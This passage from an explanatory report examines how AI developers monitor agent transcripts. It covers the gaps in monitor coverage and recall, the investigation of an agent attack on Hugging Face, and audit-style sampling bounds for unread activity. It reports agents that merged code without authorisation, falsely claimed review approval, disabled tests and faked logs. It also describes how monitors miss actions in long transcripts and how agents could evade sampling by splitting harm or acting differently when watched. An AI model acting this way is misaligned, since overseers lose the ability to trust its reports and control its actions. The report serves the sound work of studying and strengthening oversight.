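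In these cases agents merged changes into a project's main code without authorisation, falsely reported that review agents had approved their work, or disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't. The imaginary agent that deleted a failing test behaved similarly. The real agents were often in a hurry, and described skipping the check as pragmatic because the change was small.

The denominator of the 1.9% figure also includes many coding sessions with no review at all, where the agent has nothing to evade. If a quarter of the sessions had some review process, the rate among those would be 7.6%. But almost half of the severe cases came from a single user, whose sessions contained detailed review rules, so the rate for everyone else was lower. Transluce also counted a case as severe only when the transcript alone could prove it, and found that agents that omit a required step without saying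 so are harder to catch than those that do something forbidden.

This would not appear in ordinary coverage figures. A company-wide monitor might read all of these transcripts, keeping coverage at 100%, even though the review the project's owner was counting on never takes place. If the owner counts the changes a reviewer approved, a falsely reported approval raises the total.

### How much could investigators see afterwards?

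Transcripts do not always allow a complete reconstruction of what happened, even when someone decides to look. Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, with six days at OpenAI's offices, raw chains of thought and about $400,000 worth of free computing, but their account still had gaps, which they describe at length.

They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received a much broader set only on their third visit. It was chosen by searching for agents that had used the main message board, and it brought the total to about 1,300, so their first two drafts were based on roughly a fifth of the transcripts they eventually saw.

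To find out what was still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. After allowing for gaps within transcripts, they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board. The check doesn't cover messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, though the investigators' searches suggested that these were a small minority. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of systems that might have let them edit or delete messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed or removed any, but couldn't rule it out.

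Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators handed most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. These analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The analysts also tended to see events from the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One summarised an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had been deceptive.

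The investigators never caught an analyst lying, but they weren't confident that they would have. They spot-checked what they could, but acknowledged that they had to defer to the analysts a good deal and could not have done the work in the time available without them. An overseer who uses AI to review other AI's work can cover much more of it, but adds a new source of error that is as hard to inspect as the work itself.

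At least 96 of the transcripts, the 7% mentioned earlier, were also partly false. Every case of faking Wijk and colleagues found was a small and obvious trial run. They note that more skilful fakes would be harder to spot, and that their automated search missed some cases they already knew about. The agents seem to have been trying to deceive the test's scorer rather than human investigators.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and scorers see. The two statements seem to conflict, and neither report resolves the conflict because the investigations published separately. One possible explanation is that an intact log can still mislead. If an agent makes a false result appear on its screen, a log that accurately copies the screen will contain that result, even though nobody has tampered with the log. A monitor could still notice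 the deception, because the same transcripts showed the agents preparing it.

OpenAI had also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The agreed questions didn't include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

### What had OpenAI changed by November 2026?

The most important change for coverage was to the denominator, the set of activity that must be monitored. In August, OpenAI began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model then in development, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools for any purpose. OpenAI says it aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The tests behind the Hugging Face attack would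 fall under these rules, but training and evaluations of less capable models are still not covered.

Wider coverage is expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. To limit this cost, OpenAI uses cheap detectors to inspect a model's internal activity at every token, and passes anything suspicious to more capable, more expensive systems. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026) lists four automated layers followed by a human response, along with audits of current internal traffic.

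This arrangement changes what "monitored" means. In March, a capable model received the full context of nearly every coding run. In the layered system, a transcript that the cheap first-layer detectors classify as harmless may never reach a model that reads it in full. A company could report 100% coverage by its first layer and 1% by its last, and both figures would be correct. Readers would therefore need to know which layer a future figure refers to before comparing it with the 99.9%.

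OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI focuses on containing models in isolated environments. Once staff start using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely, and after release it also guards against misuse by customers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the plan, adds that training takes place without an internet connection, that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

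Containment makes gaps in coverage less dangerous by limiting what an unread agent can reach. But OpenAI was also relying on containment in July, so it would be unwise to treat the new version as a substitute for reading transcripts. The automatic stop is probably more useful, because it doesn't depend on a tired person on call deciding that a hacking test looks suspicious. The 35 seconds are a great improvement on the five and a half hours of 19 July, but they are counted from when somebody gives the order. In July, the alert that led to an order came eight days after the break-in began.

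A company can also fail to monitor a run because it doesn't know the run exists. OpenAI announced a tool called Control Room on its *Safety* news page on 9 November, and describes it as a way to track and stop AI workloads. Tracking them belongs to the inventory stage, the first of the five. If the inventory is complete, OpenAI can compare it with the list of runs its monitors have read and see which runs they missed. An agent that is on neither list won't appear in that comparison or lower the coverage figure.

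## How much do automated monitors miss in the records they read?

Monitors can also miss bad actions in transcripts they read in full. Sometimes the monitor overlooks the action. Other times it detects the action but rates it below the level of suspicion that the developer has chosen as the threshold for flagging.

Most monitors are language models working from a written instruction. The developer gives the model a transcript, usually along with the agent's assigned task, and asks how likely it is that the agent did something wrong. The model outputs a suspicion score, typically between 0 and 1, and the system flags the transcript if the score is above a threshold.

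Say a monitor reads five bad transcripts and scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05. It also reads 100 harmless ones, of which ten score above 0.1, two above 0.3 and none above 0.5. The results depend on where the developer puts the threshold:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 10% |

The monitor distinguishes bad transcripts from harmless ones equally well in all three rows. The rows differ only in how much evidence is required to flag a transcript, a requirement that also rises when a person on a long watch becomes more reluctant to report signals. A recall figure means little without its false positive rate, since a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%. To catch the fifth bad transcript, the developer would have to set the threshold below 0.05 and accept at least ten false alarms per 100 harmless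 transcripts, and probably many more.

### METR's test with hidden side tasks

In January 2026, METR published early results from SHUSHCAST, a prototype test in which an agent does a main task openly and a side task in secret. METR used the side tasks as a stand-in for sabotage. The six main tasks ranged from looking up a vote count on Wikipedia to a machine-learning exercise that would take a person several hours. The nine side tasks included counting the odd numbers in a short list, installing a software package with a severe security flaw, and solving a difficult puzzle. The monitor received the transcript and the instructions for the main task, but not the instructions for the side task.

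For each pairing of agent and monitor, METR set the threshold so that the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of the runs in which the agent did only its main task. In one pairing with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the monitor, the threshold was only 0.12, so GPT-5 flagged a transcript even if it estimated only a 13% chance of a side task.

More capable monitors caught more side tasks, and more capable agents evaded detection more often. METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete about half the time. When monitors couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's predicted fairly well how often the monitor missed the side task. The models tested are now more than a year old, but if the miss rate depends on this ratio, progress in both agents and monitors has not necessarily reduced it.

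Some of the weaker monitors missed blatant behaviour. GPT-4 Turbo gave a score of 0 to a transcript in which the agent downloaded and ran a tool that searches for security weaknesses. In another run, GPT-4o mentioned the tool but treated it as a reasonable part of the main task. METR found this second kind of mistake relatively common. It resembles the mistake of the programmers who misread proof of a defect on their screens.

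GPT-5 was a far better monitor, and caught nearly every agent that completed one of the longer and more obvious side tasks. Most of its misses involved tasks that leave almost nothing in the record, such as counting odd numbers, where the only sign may be a short answer in a notes file. METR doubts anyone could reasonably expect a monitor to catch these. At least one miss is harder to excuse, because the agent, which had to write an odd phrase into a file, repeatedly checked that the phrase was there. METR thinks a person would probably have found this suspicious, but GPT-5 scored the run at 0.03.

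METR also compared how often monitors caught an agent's completed side tasks with and without access to its reasoning:

| Agent | Reasoning hidden from monitors | Reasoning shown to monitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

Monitors may have gained less from Claude's reasoning than from GPT-5's because they saw only summaries of Claude's but saw GPT-5's in full. But *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* and *No One Monitor Fits All* both describe experiments in which some monitors did better when they saw less of the record.

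The 52% is an average over all of METR's monitors, including ones as weak as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it isn't a good estimate of the recall of a monitor that a company might use today. But METR made no special effort to get the agents to hide their side tasks well, and most behaved very suspiciously. Agents that were better at concealment would presumably have escaped detection more often.

The numbers are also imprecise. METR had about 120 harmless runs for setting each threshold, so the threshold for a 5% false positive rate depended on about six of them, and in the worst cases the margin of error spanned about 50 percentage points. METR has also corrected its results twice. It first reported that access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the catch rate by 53 points, from 39% to 92%. The second correction, in July 2026, reduced that gain to 28 points. METR specialises in this kind of measurement and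 publishes its corrections, but a company that tests its monitor once, in private, could make a similar error and not discover it.

### Long transcripts

A coding agent's transcript often exceeds 500,000 tokens, but the usual tests of monitors rarely include transcripts longer than 100,000. In *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), Martin and Roger tested monitors on longer ones by adding up to 800,000 tokens of harmless coding activity to the start of transcripts in which an AI maliciously disables a firewall. The original transcripts came from a test set called MonitorBench. They asked three of the leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether each transcript contained a harmful action. With 800,000 tokens added, the models missed the harmful action between 2 and 30 times as often as in the original transcripts.

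How serious this is depends on how often the model missed dangerous actions in short transcripts. If it missed 2% of them, a doubling brings the rate to 4%, which a company could accept, but a thirtyfold increase brings it to 60%. Since a miss rate can't exceed 100%, the thirtyfold increase can only have happened to a model that started at about 3% or less. The models that do best on short transcripts therefore have the most room to get worse.

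Each model worked from the same instruction at both lengths, so a change of threshold doesn't explain the result. Martin and Roger also found the problem in obvious cases, when they added a single, plainly malicious command to real coding transcripts. The models found these commands much more easily in short transcripts than in long ones, where none of the models caught them all.

They tried several remedies, which helped in part:

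- Letting the monitor reason for longer usually improved recall, though GPT-5.4 gained nothing from it on the firewall cases.
- Reminding the monitor after every tool call to look for malicious actions helped it find the obvious commands. It did not help with the subtler firewall cases when the transcripts were very long.
- Running the monitor at several points during a run gave it a chance to see each action while it was recent, and more frequent checks caught more.
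- Training an older model, GPT-4.1, on artificial examples made it much better at finding very similar ones, but produced no clear improvement on the firewall cases.

Repeated checking can take a lot of computation. If a run has 1,000 actions of equal length and the monitor rereads everything so far after each one, it processes about 500 times as much text as it would in a single reading at the end. Checking after every fiftieth action reduces this to about ten times as much. Computers can reuse some work between readings, but a developer still has to decide how much extra computation to use for higher recall.

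Monitors also differ in how well they handle long sessions. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes an experiment with seven models and artificial agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Average performance declined smoothly as sessions grew longer, but no single model followed that pattern. Two of the seven were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores gave no indication of the drop. A company therefore can't use a ten-minute run to predict how well its monitor will handle a two-day one.

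### Anthropic's figures for its own monitors

Developers test their monitors on known bad examples planted among ordinary activity, called seeded cases or synthetic attacks, and on separate collections of bad transcripts. Anthropic published unusually detailed results from such tests in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's main monitor at the time was Opus 4.6, which read both what the agent had received and what it had produced. Anthropic first had it answer immediately, then switched to a version that reasoned before answering. The two versions flagged these shares of each group of transcripts:

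| Transcripts | Answering immediately | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Internal test set with 200,000 harmless tokens added | 81% | 87% |
| Internal test set with 400,000 harmless tokens added | 77% | 87% |
| Hard MonitorBench cases | 90% | 87% |
| Hard MonitorBench cases with 200,000 harmless tokens in front | 68% | 63% |
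| Real internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The last row is roughly the false positive rate, because nearly all real traffic is harmless. The reasoning version caught more of the synthetic cases but also flagged about three times as much real traffic. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a lower threshold for flagging rather than from being better at telling harmful traffic from harmless. The drop from 90% to 87% on the hard cases means little because there were only 20 of them.

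This monitor also missed more when transcripts were longer. On the hard cases, the share that the reasoning version missed rose from 13% to 37% when Anthropic added 200,000 harmless tokens. In a further test with more padding, the reasoning version missed 68% and the version that answered immediately missed 95%. Anthropic considers that test less representative of its actual setup, in which the monitor runs many times over the course of a transcript.

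A second monitor read only the agent's output, one step at a time. It flagged at least 96% of transcripts in two tests based on hidden side tasks, but 72% of synthetic passages of misaligned reasoning. It sometimes missed passages where the model considered a harmful action and then decided against it, even when Anthropic thought the signal was clear enough to catch.

Each of these percentages is an average over cases that somebody chose. The METR researcher who tried to get past Anthropic's monitors also supplied test cases. The reasoning version did well on about three-quarters of the moderately difficult approaches but almost never caught the researcher's best one. Its recall was 100% in one row of Anthropic's results and about 0% in another. Seeded cases may also not resemble real misconduct. When METR (2025) released MALT, a collection of agent transcripts for testing monitors, it cautioned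 that many of the prompted examples were obvious and that a high score on them isn't sufficient evidence that a monitor would detect real dangers.

GovAI objects that Anthropic reports how often monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks get through the later filters to a human. The April report does contain one small test, in which Anthropic planted five transcripts in a day's traffic. The second stage, which discards 95% of the flags it receives, surfaced four. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 28% and 99%. Anthropic calls the test simple, and hadn't run one like it for the second monitor's flags.

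In two real incidents, Mythos Preview mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the second stage didn't surface either, probably because Anthropic had designed that stage to prioritise actions that could lead to catastrophe. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was running its main monitor on a newer model, Opus 4.8, by August, so the April figures may no longer describe the monitor well.

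### Ten thousand flags and time to read five hundred

Bad transcripts are so rare that even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Take a company with 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad, and a monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate:

100 × 80% = 80 true flags

999,900 × 1% = 9,999 false flags

Of the 10,079 flagged transcripts, fewer than one in a hundred is bad. If staff have time to read 500 of them, chosen at random, the number of bad cases they can expect to meet is:

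500 × 80 / 10,079 ≈ 4

The monitor's recall is 80%, but people see only 4% of the bad cases. A manager who hears the 80% figure and assumes staff follow up the flags would overestimate the company's detection rate twentyfold.

The assumption that 100 in a million transcripts are bad is plausible. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards, or starting subagents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, which is fewer than 100 in a million. However, that rate counts single outputs instead of whole transcripts and leaves out whatever the monitoring missed.

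Because people's time is limited, a monitor with lower recall can lead them to more bad cases. Here are four possible settings for the same million transcripts, with invented rates:

| Recall | False positive rate | Total flags | Bad cases among the 500 or fewer that staff read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 50,090 | 1 |
| 80% | 1% | 10,079 | 4 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 1,060 | 28 |
| 40% | 0.01% | 140 | 40 |

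At its strictest setting, the monitor misses 60 of the 100 bad cases, but staff have time to read everything it flags. At its most sensitive setting, it misses only five, but it flags more than staff can read, and they find just one bad case. A company that chose a setting by recall alone would pick the worst of the four.

Staff can start with the highest scores instead of choosing at random. This effectively raises the threshold until the flags fit the time available, and in this example they would see between 40 and 60 bad cases. That result depends on bad transcripts scoring near the top, which they don't always do. GPT-5, for example, gave the agent with the odd phrase a score of 0.03.

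A second automated stage works in a similar way. If it discards 95% of the 10,079 flags, about 500 remain, which staff can read in full. If it also keeps four-fifths of the bad cases, as in Anthropic's small test, staff will see about 64 of them, compared with four if they read flags at random. If it keeps only 28%, the low end of the range consistent with that test, they will see about 22. Either result is a large improvement, but a company that doesn't know which rate applies can't tell whether it finds most of its bad cases or fewer than a quarter.

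### How builders misjudge their own monitors

A monitor can pass its builder's tests and still be useless. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) gives an example, although its builders were AI agents and its monitors were small programs that watched an arcade game. Each agent wrote a program to play Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. The researchers then asked each agent to write a monitor that would raise an alarm if a change to the game made the game-playing program fail.

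In one version of the experiment, the researchers told the agents to record every kind of object and the normal range of every number in the game, and warned them that ranges based on a few episodes would be too narrow. They also told the agents to set aside some normal episodes, discard any range that didn't hold in them, and finish only when at least four such episodes raised no alarm. Every monitor passed the final test run by the agent that wrote it, which typically covered six episodes. When the researchers ran the monitors on 1,600 other normal episodes, the monitors raised alarms in 99.6% of the episodes.

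The monitors probably raised no alarms in the six test episodes because the agents had used those episodes to build the monitors. Every monitor raised alarms in at least 90% of normal episodes. If the six had been a fair sample of normal episodes, the chance of a monitor raising no alarms in any of them would have been at most 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

To see how that could happen, imagine a monitor that watches 1,000 numbers, each with a 0.5% chance of leaving its range in any normal episode. Over six episodes, about 30 of them will do so. The author removes those 30, reruns the same six episodes and gets no alarms, which was bound to happen. But 970 numbers remain, and if they vary independently, the chance that at least one leaves its range in a new episode is:

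1 − 0.995⁹⁷⁰ ≈ 99%

The instructions sounded like good practice, and the researchers had predicted in writing that they would reduce false alarms to 10% or less. The monitors caught every real failure, so an author who looked only at recall would have been pleased. But they also raised so many false alarms that anyone receiving them would soon have stopped reading them.

Cao and colleagues also found the opposite problem. While improving their programs, the agents had written checks into them that should have raised an alarm when something changed. In four of the five settings the researchers tried, these checks missed at least half of the failures. One check in Seaquest confirmed that the submarine picked up a diver whenever it touched one. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never touched any, so the check had nothing to test and raised no alarm while the number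 of rescues fell to zero.

The agents had kept whichever version of a program scored best at the game, and nothing rewarded a check for noticing failure. When the researchers told new agents, built on an OpenAI model, that only an alarm would get them called back for repairs, the share of failures their Seaquest checks missed fell from 69% to 6%. Three open-weight models given the same explanation in another setting still missed at least 84% of failures.

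The study can't show how often companies misjudge their monitors, because a company's engineers have more data and experience than these agents, and a model that reads transcripts has little in common with a program that watches for divers. But an engineer can easily make the same mistake by rewording a monitor's instruction until it flags every case in the test set, then reporting its recall on that set. Test results also go out of date. Anthropic says it regularly changes its second-stage filters without measuring the effect on recall.

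### What monitors find that people would not

Any criticism of monitors should take into account how little people could see without them. If the staff in the earlier example had no monitor and read 500 of the million transcripts at random, they could expect to find 0.05 bad cases, or one in every twenty batches of that size. If they read 500 randomly chosen flagged transcripts instead, they could expect to find four, or 80 times as many.

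As part of its search for models that had reached the open internet, Anthropic had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan had picked out. A person spending five minutes on each transcript and working 2,000 hours a year would need about 380 years to read them all. Claude found the four known incidents again, and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but four known incidents are a very small test of recall.

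Monitors have also found misconduct that staff had not reported. Anthropic's monitoring found several instances of dishonesty by Mythos Preview that nobody had otherwise detected. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor read tens of millions of internal coding transcripts in its first five months and found incidents that employees had not reported and that might otherwise have been missed. It sent people only about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no alerts of the highest severity from real use.

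OpenAI's monitor raises at most about one alert per 10,000 transcripts, so reviewers could plausibly read every alert instead of facing ten thousand flags. Such a strict setting usually lowers recall, which can't be measured from the number of alerts. The extra incidents are good evidence that the monitor detects things employees miss, but they don't show whether it found nearly all the misconduct in those transcripts or a tenth of it.

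## What can a clean sample prove about activity nobody has read?

A company can look for what its monitor misses by having people read some of the transcripts that the monitor didn't flag. Suppose the monitor left 1,000,000 transcripts unflagged last month. Staff pick 300 of them at random, read them and find nothing wrong. This result is compatible with about 10,000 bad transcripts among the other 999,700, even if the readers never make a mistake. Staff may still conclude that almost all the unread transcripts are clean.

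Financial auditors can't examine every invoice at a large firm either. Their profession has detailed rules for drawing conclusions from the few they do examine.

### How auditors choose what to read

Auditors in many countries follow an international standard on sampling, ISA 530. The Irish regulator's edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), defines the population as the entire set of data the auditor wants to draw conclusions about. The sampling units are the individual items in the population, such as invoices. For the company, the population is last month's unflagged transcripts, and each transcript is a sampling unit.

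In statistical sampling, auditors select items at random and use probability theory to work out how wrong the result could be. The standard also lets them use their judgment to pick items that seem typical, but only random selection supports the calculations below.

A sample can mislead in two ways. Sampling risk is the risk that the sample happens to differ from the population, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Non-sampling risk covers every other cause of a wrong conclusion, such as reading a false invoice without realising it is false. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American equivalent of ISA 530, warns that an auditor can check every transaction and still miss a serious error.

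Auditors also have to sample from the right population. A sample of recorded sales can't reveal sales that the firm never recorded, so the PCAOB suggests starting from shipping documents instead. Likewise, a sample of stored transcripts can't include a run that nobody logged. To find such runs, the company would need to start from another record, such as its computing bills.

If an auditor selects an item whose paperwork is missing and no other check will do, IAASA requires the auditor to count the item as an error. A company could apply the same rule to transcripts. If three of the 300 are lost or cut short, staff should count them as bad, because replacing them with readable ones would hide the gap. The rule would have mattered in the Hugging Face incident, where the transcripts had gaps.

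### Which part of audit risk belongs to the overseer?

PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter. Audit risk has three parts. Inherent risk is how prone the accounts are to such errors before any controls are applied. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch such an error in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss the error, which corresponds to the chance that an overseer misses a bad action.

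An appendix to AS 2315 splits detection risk in two and multiplies the parts:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is audit risk, IR is inherent risk and CR is control risk. AP is the chance that broad checks, such as comparing this year's totals with last year's, miss the error. TD is the chance that detailed tests of individual items then miss it. In one of the PCAOB's examples, IR is 100%, CR is 50%, AP is 30% and TD is 33%, which gives an audit risk of about 5%.

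Suppose an AI agent is certain to attempt a bad action, access limits stop it half the time, a monitor misses 30% of what gets through, and human readers miss 33% of what the monitor missed. The chance that the action succeeds unnoticed is again about 5%. Here the monitor is one of the overseer's own procedures, so its misses are part of detection risk. An outside auditor assessing the company would count the same monitor as one of the company's controls.

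A bad action has to pass all five stages described earlier before anyone recognises it, so their success rates are multiplied. In the audit model, any one layer of defence is enough to stop or catch the error, so the failure rates are multiplied instead. The result looks reassuring, but the layers may share weaknesses. If the readers miss everything that the monitor missed, the 5% becomes 15%.

The PCAOB presents the model as a planning aid, not an exact formula, and assumes that non-sampling risk is negligible because audit firms have quality controls. Overseers of AI agents can't safely assume that this risk is negligible, since programmers in the laboratory often misjudged code they had read and tested.

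### The rule of three

Suppose a share *p* of the transcripts is bad. A randomly chosen transcript is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* transcripts in a sample are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on *p*, we look for the value that would make a clean sample quite surprising. By convention, this means a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

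n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when some were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. The paper advised using it for samples larger than 30.

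| Clean transcripts read | Upper bound on the bad share | Bad transcripts this allows per million |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Showing that fewer than 1 in 100,000 transcripts are bad therefore takes about 300,000 clean ones. At five minutes each, reading them would take one person 12.5 working years.

The first row matches an example in AS 2315, where an auditor finds no breaches of a control in 60 items and concludes that the true rate is unlikely to exceed 5%. Auditors can often accept 5%, because a payment without the required signature may still be proper. At that rate, a million transcripts could include 50,000 bad ones, which is probably too many for a company looking for sabotage by its agents.

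Once a population is large, its size hardly affects the bound on how often problems occur. A clean random sample of 300 transcripts gives almost the same bound whether it comes from 100,000 transcripts or 100 million. The fact that humans read less than 0.01% of agent activity at leading AI companies therefore does not in itself show that oversight is poor. If staff read 50 random transcripts a week for a year and found no problems, those 2,600 transcripts would give a bound of about 0.12%. The 50 or so transcripts that reach people each week at Anthropic can't be used this way, because monitors flagged them and they are not a random sample.

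The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate may be far below it or even zero. If exactly 1% of transcripts were bad, a random sample of 300 would come out clean 5% of the time, but that doesn't make 1% a good estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such upper bounds out of caution can backfire in later decisions, and recommends combining the sample with whatever else is known.

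For example, suppose staff read 300 transcripts from one team and find nothing, then read 3,000 from another and find nine bad ones. The upper bound is 1% for the first team and about 0.5% for the second. A company that ranked the teams by upper bound would send its investigators to the first team, where staff had found nothing. Similarly, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance uses the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale, which can make some look more common than they are.

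### What if the readers miss things?

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who see a report of no side effects to ask how many patients took part and for how long, and also how thoroughly anyone looked. The rule of three covers only the number. To account for thoroughness, let *s* be the readers' recall. A random transcript then leads to a discovery only if it is bad and the reader notices, which has a probability of *p* × *s*. Replacing *p* with *ps* in the derivation gives:

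p ≈ 3 / (ns)

Vets use the same reasoning to show that a region is free of a cattle disease using tests that miss some infected animals. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, give the chance of finding at least one case as 1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. The formula assumes no false alarms remain, which is reasonable if people investigate every positive result until they settle it.

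In *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, the plan for a large English survey of coronavirus infections, researchers assumed that their swab tests would detect 65% of infections. They calculated that 476 negative tests in a district would rule out a prevalence above 1.2%. The formula above gives just under 1%. Allowing a 2.5% chance of a clean sample instead of 5% replaces the 3 with 3.7 and gives 1.2%.

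For transcripts, nobody has a well-established value of *s*. In the laboratory experiment with coding agents, people fixed 39% of silent defects. If readers caught bad transcripts at that rate, the company's 300 clean transcripts would allow a bad share of:

3 / (300 × 0.39) ≈ 2.5%

That is about 25,000 of the million transcripts. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take around 770,000 clean transcripts from a much larger population, or 32 years of one person's work. The 39% comes from a different setting, so the readers' real recall could be much higher or lower. The company could measure their recall by planting known cases among the 300.

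A single value of *s* also averages over different kinds of misconduct. Readers may catch nearly every deleted test but miss every case in which an agent shifts all the labels by one video frame. Where *s* is zero, as it is for the shifted labels, a clean sample is no evidence that the misconduct is absent, however many transcripts people read in the same way.

### Samples that only look random

Both formulas fail if staff don't choose the transcripts at random. The most obvious mistake is to read only transcripts that were already flagged, or only short ones. A less obvious one is haphazard selection, where people choose without a system but try not to favour particular items. IAASA lets auditors use this method for non-statistical samples but considers it unsuitable for statistical ones.

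*The effectiveness of increasing sample size* describes an experiment in which 142 people picked haphazard samples from two populations and chose certain items too often. Some experts had recommended making haphazard samples up to twice as large to compensate, but larger samples produced no significant improvement in one population and only a minor one in the other. Reading more items reduces sampling error, but it doesn't necessarily correct a preference for certain items.

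Picking every fiftieth transcript usually works if the starting point is random. But suppose a company launches agents in batches of 50, and the first agent in each batch coordinates the others. The sample will then contain either only coordinators' transcripts or none at all from coordinators. A computer can draw a random sample in seconds, so a company with stored transcripts has little reason to take this risk.

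### Incidents that come in clusters

Staff may find it easier to choose some projects at random and read several transcripts from each. Agents on the same project often share instructions, tools and mistakes, so the tenth transcript from a project adds less information than the first one from a new project. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

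D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here *b* is the number of transcripts from each project, and ρ measures how alike transcripts from the same project are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). Suppose staff read ten transcripts from each of 30 projects, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 2.8, so the 300 transcripts count as about 107 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to 2.8%. If each project's transcripts were all good or all bad, the 300 would count as 30, and the bound would be 10%.

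Stevenson reports that ρ is typically between 0 and 0.05 for non-communicable diseases and rarely exceeds 0.4. It could plausibly be higher for agents, since many of them may be copies of one model following the same instruction.

When staff draw transcripts individually from the whole list, the bound on the bad share holds even if the bad transcripts are clustered. But that share can still be a poor guide to danger. Suppose that 700 of the million transcripts come from one coordinated attack, about the number of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. They make up 0.07% of the total, so a random sample of 300 has an 81% chance of containing none of them. The company could truthfully report that at most 1% of its transcripts were bad, yet miss the attack. A clean sample from one month also can't rule out an attack the next month.

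### Harm in pieces, and agents that know who is watching

An agent might copy a password in one run, and another agent might use it a week later. If each transcript looks harmless on its own, a reader has to see both to detect the theft. In a random sample of 300 transcripts from a million, the chance of including a particular transcript is about 1 in 3,300, but the chance of including a particular pair is about 1 in 11 million. Even a perfect reader would almost certainly miss the theft because the sample would not contain both transcripts.

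The company could sample larger units, such as whole projects with all their agents and subagents. The chance of including both halves of the theft would then equal the chance of choosing that project. But each unit would take far longer to read, so staff would read fewer of them, and the rule of three would give a weaker bound. That bound would also apply to the share of bad projects, not the share of bad transcripts.

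The formulas also assume that the agents in the sample behave like the rest. Choosing transcripts after the runs have finished helps, because an agent can't tell in advance whether its own will be among the 300. But if staff sample only from an environment where agents can see signs that people are watching, the result applies only to that environment. Agents could misbehave in one run in 50 elsewhere, and the sample would still be clean.

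If an agent expects that someone may read any of its transcripts, it might behave well everywhere or hide what it does. Hiding lowers the readers' recall, so a company that kept using its old value of *s* would calculate a bound that is too low. This is a practical concern because some agents in the Hugging Face incident faked their logs.

### Reading more where more is at stake

Auditors rarely treat all items alike. IAASA describes stratification, in which the auditor divides the population into groups with similar characteristics and samples each group separately. In its example, 20% of the items make up 90% of an account's value, so the auditor tests those items as a group and draws a separate conclusion about the remaining 10% of the value. The PCAOB says auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk, such as one that could by itself contain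 an error too large to tolerate.

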